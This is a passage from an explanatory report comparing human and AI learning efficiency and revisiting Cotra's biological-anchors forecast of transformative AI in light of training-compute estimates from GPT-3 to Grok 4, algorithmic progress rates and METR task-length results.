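Developers have also had little reason to use data sparingly. When fresh text was plentiful, the cheapest way to improve a model was usually to give it more text, even though training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using an equal amount of new text. Kim and colleagues expect this to change because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the compute used to train on it quadruples.

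The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well researchers can train language models on little data. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), competitors train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the stricter version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives the results from more than 30 entries, which the organisers compared on grammar, other language tasks and how well the models generalised. The winning entries used a design called LTG-BERT and beat models trained on trillions of words. Other entries did well by training on shorter passages or having a small model learn from a larger one.

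Some of the gap therefore reflects what developers chose to optimise. Learning which sentences are grammatical takes much less data than learning law, medicine and a dozen programming languages, and the largest training sets have to cover all of these. But the BabyLM winners were nowhere near able to do an adult's job. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* still describes language models as needing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children while doing worse than people on many tests.

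Another way to stretch a limited supply of text is to have a model write variations on it. In a method from 2025 called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns how related documents in its training set differ and then writes new ones on the same subjects. The method gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. It also requires extra computation to find the related documents and to train and run the model that writes the new ones.

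### Replay and imagined practice

People can learn from an experience more than once by remembering it, and they can rehearse things that haven't happened. Some AI systems do something similar with a world model, a learned simulation where they can try out actions. EfficientZero V2 practises in its world model and reuses old experience. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did badly in games where rewards were rare and it had to explore, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* against about 70,000 for people. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training.

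Byrnes doesn't think this closes the gap with people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to count all 40 million. A person imagining a chess game notices little else, so imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it. One reader asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. If it did, a person's practice could be orders of magnitude larger than one would estimate by counting words. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't have time to explain why.

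*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence about replay. Fifteen American families agreed to have their homes recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days. The researchers trained a separate network for each of eight children, using the 6 to 27 million words recorded around that child. Each network started with random parameters and processed the speech in its original order. It first learned to divide the speech into short units of sound, then to predict the next unit.

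Raviv and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a girl they call Coral, which contained about 10 million tokens a year, but it struggled to learn words from a single pass. Alexander Antipov's Russian-language account of the study, *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (2026), reports that it had learned no words by the equivalent of her second birthday. The researchers then had the network go back over earlier speech at the end of each day, mostly from recent days, to imitate how the brain may replay memories during sleep. With 25 to 30 exposures a day, it learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist by 24 months, at about Coral's pace. With only 30 percent of each day's speech it learned 80 of them, and with 10 percent it learned none.

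"Learning" a word here means predicting its sounds correctly at least 15 times in different contexts. The networks didn't learn what any word referred to, and Raviv and colleagues trained them on clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates for each child, so the close match in pace is partly a result of fitting.

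In an earlier study, a network did learn to connect words with things. Researchers trained it on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera on one child's head, according to Scientific American. PsyPost reports that the network matched words to pictures correctly 61.6 percent of the time for 22 kinds of object, and 34.7 percent of the time with new pictures.

These studies show that ordinary networks can learn parts of language from as much data as a child gets, but children go on to use what they learn. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), Frank estimates that a toddler hears 10 to 30 million words before producing intelligible sentences. He says that training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives you "a nonsense generator".

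### Is learning from a prompt a fairer comparison?

One objection is that the gap is mostly an illusion, because all these comparisons are between an untrained network and a person with a lifetime of preparation. A fairer comparison with an adult's learning speed would give a fully trained model the new material in its prompt. Frontier models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use new software after reading its manual once. Their parameters don't change when they do this. They apply what they learned in training, much as a child who already knows about animals can learn "zebra" from one picture.

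This is a good reply to claims that neural networks can never learn quickly. It also suggests that training is more like evolution and childhood combined than childhood alone, in which case 200 million tokens understates the human side of the comparison.

Patel answers that trained models still learn most new skills slowly. An educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for a single skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. If the training data only replaced what evolution gives people, a trained model should need about as many examples as a person does to learn something new, but it still needs far more for skills that don't fit in a prompt.

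Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Current models understand it because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code about it. If the next model's training data included only a few papers about a new technique, the model would not understand that technique nearly as well. Forethought lists learning from material in the prompt among the abilities that companies could improve to get round this, which suggests that models do not yet do it well enough.

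Patel and Byrnes both think current models lack something important that the brain has. Others find the gap less mysterious and think prior knowledge, larger networks, world models and replay could together close most of it. They expect this to take more computation, because most of these methods save data by doing more work on each example. They would estimate that training a human-level AI takes at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer graphics processor can supply. Byrnes guesses that one such processor would be enough, even for training from scratch, though he bases this mainly on what he thinks the brain computes and only partly on how little data it needs.

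The experiments support the first view for methods that already exist. Kim and colleagues saved data by training several models and repeating the text, and Raviv and colleagues needed 25 to 30 exposures where a single pass had failed. Neither result rules out a better algorithm of the kind Byrnes has in mind. Forethought expects AI researchers to find a much more data-efficient algorithm once AI can do most of the research. Patel thinks it is still unclear whether models that learn this slowly could solve the problem themselves.

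## What happened when training runs passed this amount of computation?

GPT-3 came close to the lifetime figure in 2020. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3.1e23 FLOP

GPT-3's training used about a third of 1e24 FLOP. A person reads about three tokens per second, so if three tokens count as one subjective second, training used about 3e12 FLOP per subjective second. The brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is more than 300 times as high. But GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of reading, which made up most of the difference in total computation.

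By some estimates, GPT-3's training run had already used more computation than a human lifetime. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range, which makes 30 years of life about 1e23 FLOP. The reader thought GPT-3 was equivalent to 10 percent of a brain at best, roughly the part that handles language.

In 2020, Cotra judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language, although it had been trained on far more text about almost any topic than any person has read. Most of the tasks it did well were ones a person could finish in under a minute.

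### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Google's PaLM passed 1e24 FLOP in 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.5e24 FLOP by the same formula. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP, or 21 times the lifetime figure. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed later that year at about 5e26 FLOP, which is 500 times the lifetime figure and half of Cotra's original median of 1e27.

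Most of these numbers are estimates by outsiders. When a developer gives enough detail, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's size and data or from the chips and training time. Otherwise it may use benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 1e27 FLOP within six months of Grok 4. A run that large may already have happened without being disclosed, since developers often keep their training compute secret. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model on 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, in *Will a U.S.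 or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

Training compute grew faster than some forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* had projected about 8e25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025, with a range reaching 1.4e26. Training Grok 4 took six times the central projection.

Models' abilities grew along with training computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 and reached about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend backwards gives lengths of seconds for GPT-3 and minutes for GPT-4.

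### Converting to the algorithms of 2020

Comparing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP directly with Cotra's 1e27 is misleading, because her figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. The fairer comparison uses effective compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's effective compute was:

5e26 × 3^5 = 5e26 × 243 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

This is about 120 times the lifetime hypothesis's original median and 12 times the median of 1e28 that Cotra used after cutting the low end. It is still about 1/80 of the short-horizon median of 1e31.

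Cotra expected much slower progress. She assumed the lifetime requirement would halve every three and a half years, so it would fall by a factor of only 2.7 in five years. On that assumption, Grok 4's training run counts as 1.3e27 FLOP, just above the original median and well below 1e28.

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to estimate how the computation needed to reach a fixed score changed over time. It halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. The table applies several rates to Grok 4. The table's last column approximates the lifetime hypothesis with a symmetric bell curve on a log scale, centred on 1e27 with a standard deviation of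 five orders of magnitude.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Share of the lifetime distribution below this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years (Cotra, lifetime hypothesis) | 2.7 | 1.3e27 | 51% |
| 22 months (slow end of Ho and colleagues) | 6.6 | 3.3e27 | 54% |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 243 | 1.2e29 | 66% |
| 2 months (fast end of Ho and colleagues) | 1.1e9 | 5e35 | 96% |

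The fast end would place Grok 4 above the median of Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis, which is hard to believe because nobody found that model transformative. But even the slow end and the central estimate differ by a factor of nearly 40.

The conversion is uncertain for other reasons too. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and progress at this may not carry over to doing a job. The average rate may also be too high for Grok 4, which would make 1.2e29 too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

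Cotra's requirement for 2020 may also already include part of the gain. She allowed researchers two to five years to work out a design, so multiplying by five years of later progress could count some of their work twice. Training FLOP also leaves out the computation used to generate an answer, which has contributed a good deal to models' performance since 2024. An adult brain uses computation to think too, but the lifetime figure doesn't count that separately.

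### Has any of these models been transformative?

By February 2026, AI agents had completed some software projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The results weren't perfect, but Planned Obsolescence describes them as better than most people expected.

Those projects had unusually precise specifications. On METR's tasks, which come with looser instructions, agents of the same period managed only much shorter jobs.

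Cotra's test was economic growth ten times as fast as before, and nothing like this has shown up in the economy.

A new model's effects take time to show up in economic statistics because businesses are slow to change how they work. Growth so far is therefore better evidence about the models of 2024 and 2025 than about the newest ones.

### How much does this count against the hypothesis?

At the threefold rate, Grok 4 reached a point 2.1 orders of magnitude above the lifetime hypothesis's original median. Cotra's distribution was so wide that this gap is only 0.42 standard deviations. About 34 percent of the probability still lies above that point, so the result is not a clear failure of the hypothesis.

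Cotra's market argument had already removed 30 percent of the distribution, all of it below 1e27. The remaining probability therefore falls by about half, from 70 percent to 34 percent. Her adjusted median of 1e28 suggests a reduction of slightly more than half, because 1.2e29 lies above it. Halving the hypothesis's 5 percent weight leaves 2.5 percent, or closer to 3 percent after rescaling, because the other hypotheses also lose some probability. At Cotra's slower rate, about 70 percent of the remaining distribution survives, and the weight falls only to about 3.5 percent.

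Using a later model would change little. With another year of algorithmic progress, a run of the same size in 2026 would count as 3.6e29 FLOP, but that raises the share of the distribution below it only from 66 to 70 percent. The hypothesis is so vague that even a great deal of contrary evidence may not rule it out, and favorable evidence supports it only weakly.

The calculation also assumes that developers spent the computation in a way that fairly tested the hypothesis. They more or less did for one of Cotra's two routes, a network much smaller than the brain that learns from tasks with feedback within seconds. Developers have since trained many networks of that general kind with far more than 1e24 FLOP, mostly to predict the next token. These networks were much more capable than GPT-3 but were not transformative.

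Cotra's other route needed a roughly brain-sized model that learned as efficiently as a baby. Nobody has tried this, because nobody knows how to build such a model. Byrnes's version of the argument is untested for the same reason, since it requires someone to discover the brain's learning algorithm first. Large training runs with today's algorithms are evidence that this discovery hasn't happened, but they provide very little evidence about how much computation the brain's algorithm would need.

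### The market argument in hindsight

Cotra argued that if a transformative model were cheap to train, some company would already have trained one. Her conclusion has held up, since developers have now trained models throughout the range from 1e23 to 5e26 FLOP, with better algorithms than she assumed, and none was transformative. If anything, she lowered the anchor's probabilities too little. She kept three quarters of the original probability at 1e26 FLOP, and these results would now justify removing nearly all of it.

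Cotra's reasoning looks weaker, because it assumed companies had noticed what was worth buying. At the price she used for 2020, about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost around $210 million. Several companies could have paid that, but none did. The industry has since decided that such models are worth enormous investment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at $35 billion.

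So the lack of a $200 million training run in 2020 was poor evidence about what such a run could achieve. Investors had missed a large opportunity, though a much smaller one than the lifetime hypothesis implied. The market argument is stronger when the claimed opportunity is larger, because companies are more likely to overlook a valuable product for three years than one that would multiply economic growth by ten.

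### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had previously given it a 15 percent chance by 2036. She now gave it 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, and 60 percent by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her requirements for the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up AI development many times over, and the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science.

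This also weakened her case for long training horizons. She had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. But much of AI research consists of programming and small experiments that give quick feedback, so a model might speed it up without that ability, and systems that learn efficiently could come later, with AI's help. Cotra had seen little evidence in those two years that machine learning was approaching human sample efficiency. She moved her forecast earlier because she thought the first transformative models could be built without it, a view that favours the short-horizon hypothesis over the lifetime one.

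The Chinchilla results, however, implied a later date. Cotra's report had the data requirement grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but Chinchilla showed that the two should grow in proportion, so a network as large as the brain would need more data and more computation. Some readers found it odd that learning how to train models with less computation should make her forecast later. It did so because she fixed the model's size in advance from the brain. Someone who fixed the level of performance instead would have moved the date closer.

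By 2026 Cotra was working at METR and forecasting from measured abilities. In January she predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that this task length would be under about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

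Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence that her prediction was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. She also thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would be doing all AI research without people by the end of 2026. She considered this much more likely within three to five years, because models still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity.

### Was the human lifetime the mistake?

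In a 2026 retrospective on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced the report's late date mainly to its forecast of algorithmic progress. He drew on a report card by John Crox, who had compared Epoch AI's data with Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. Both models had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by 140,000.

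Most of this difference comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of 30 percent. That alone accounts for a factor of about 65 over five years. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and chip prices, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet. They found that the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

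The main problem was the AlexNet trend itself, which even without Cotra's adjustment gives a factor of only 13 over five years, compared with 243 at the threefold yearly rate. Alexander thinks the rates differ because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had plenty. In 2022, a reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had already asked whether efficiency was doubling every year instead of every two and a half years.

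When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the rest of the framework was sound. He also thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis gives almost the same date.

There is good evidence that the forecast misjudged algorithmic progress, but the corrected model's date of 2030 can't confirm the compute requirement used to produce it. Nobody has yet observed how much computation a transformative model takes. Transformative AI could arrive before 2030 if the requirement was also too high, and will arrive later if it was too low.

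Alexander is less convincing when he rules out the short-horizon hypothesis because models can already do tasks that take people seconds. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns how soon a model gets feedback during training. A model that learned mostly from immediate feedback on the next token may still be able to work for hours.

If Cotra had relied on the lifetime hypothesis alone, she would have made the opposite error and forecast transformative AI too early. Starting from GPT-3, if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, effective compute reaches 1e27 FLOP in 2023 and 1e28 in 2024. A forecaster who treated either median as a firm threshold would have expected transformative AI by the year effective compute reached it.
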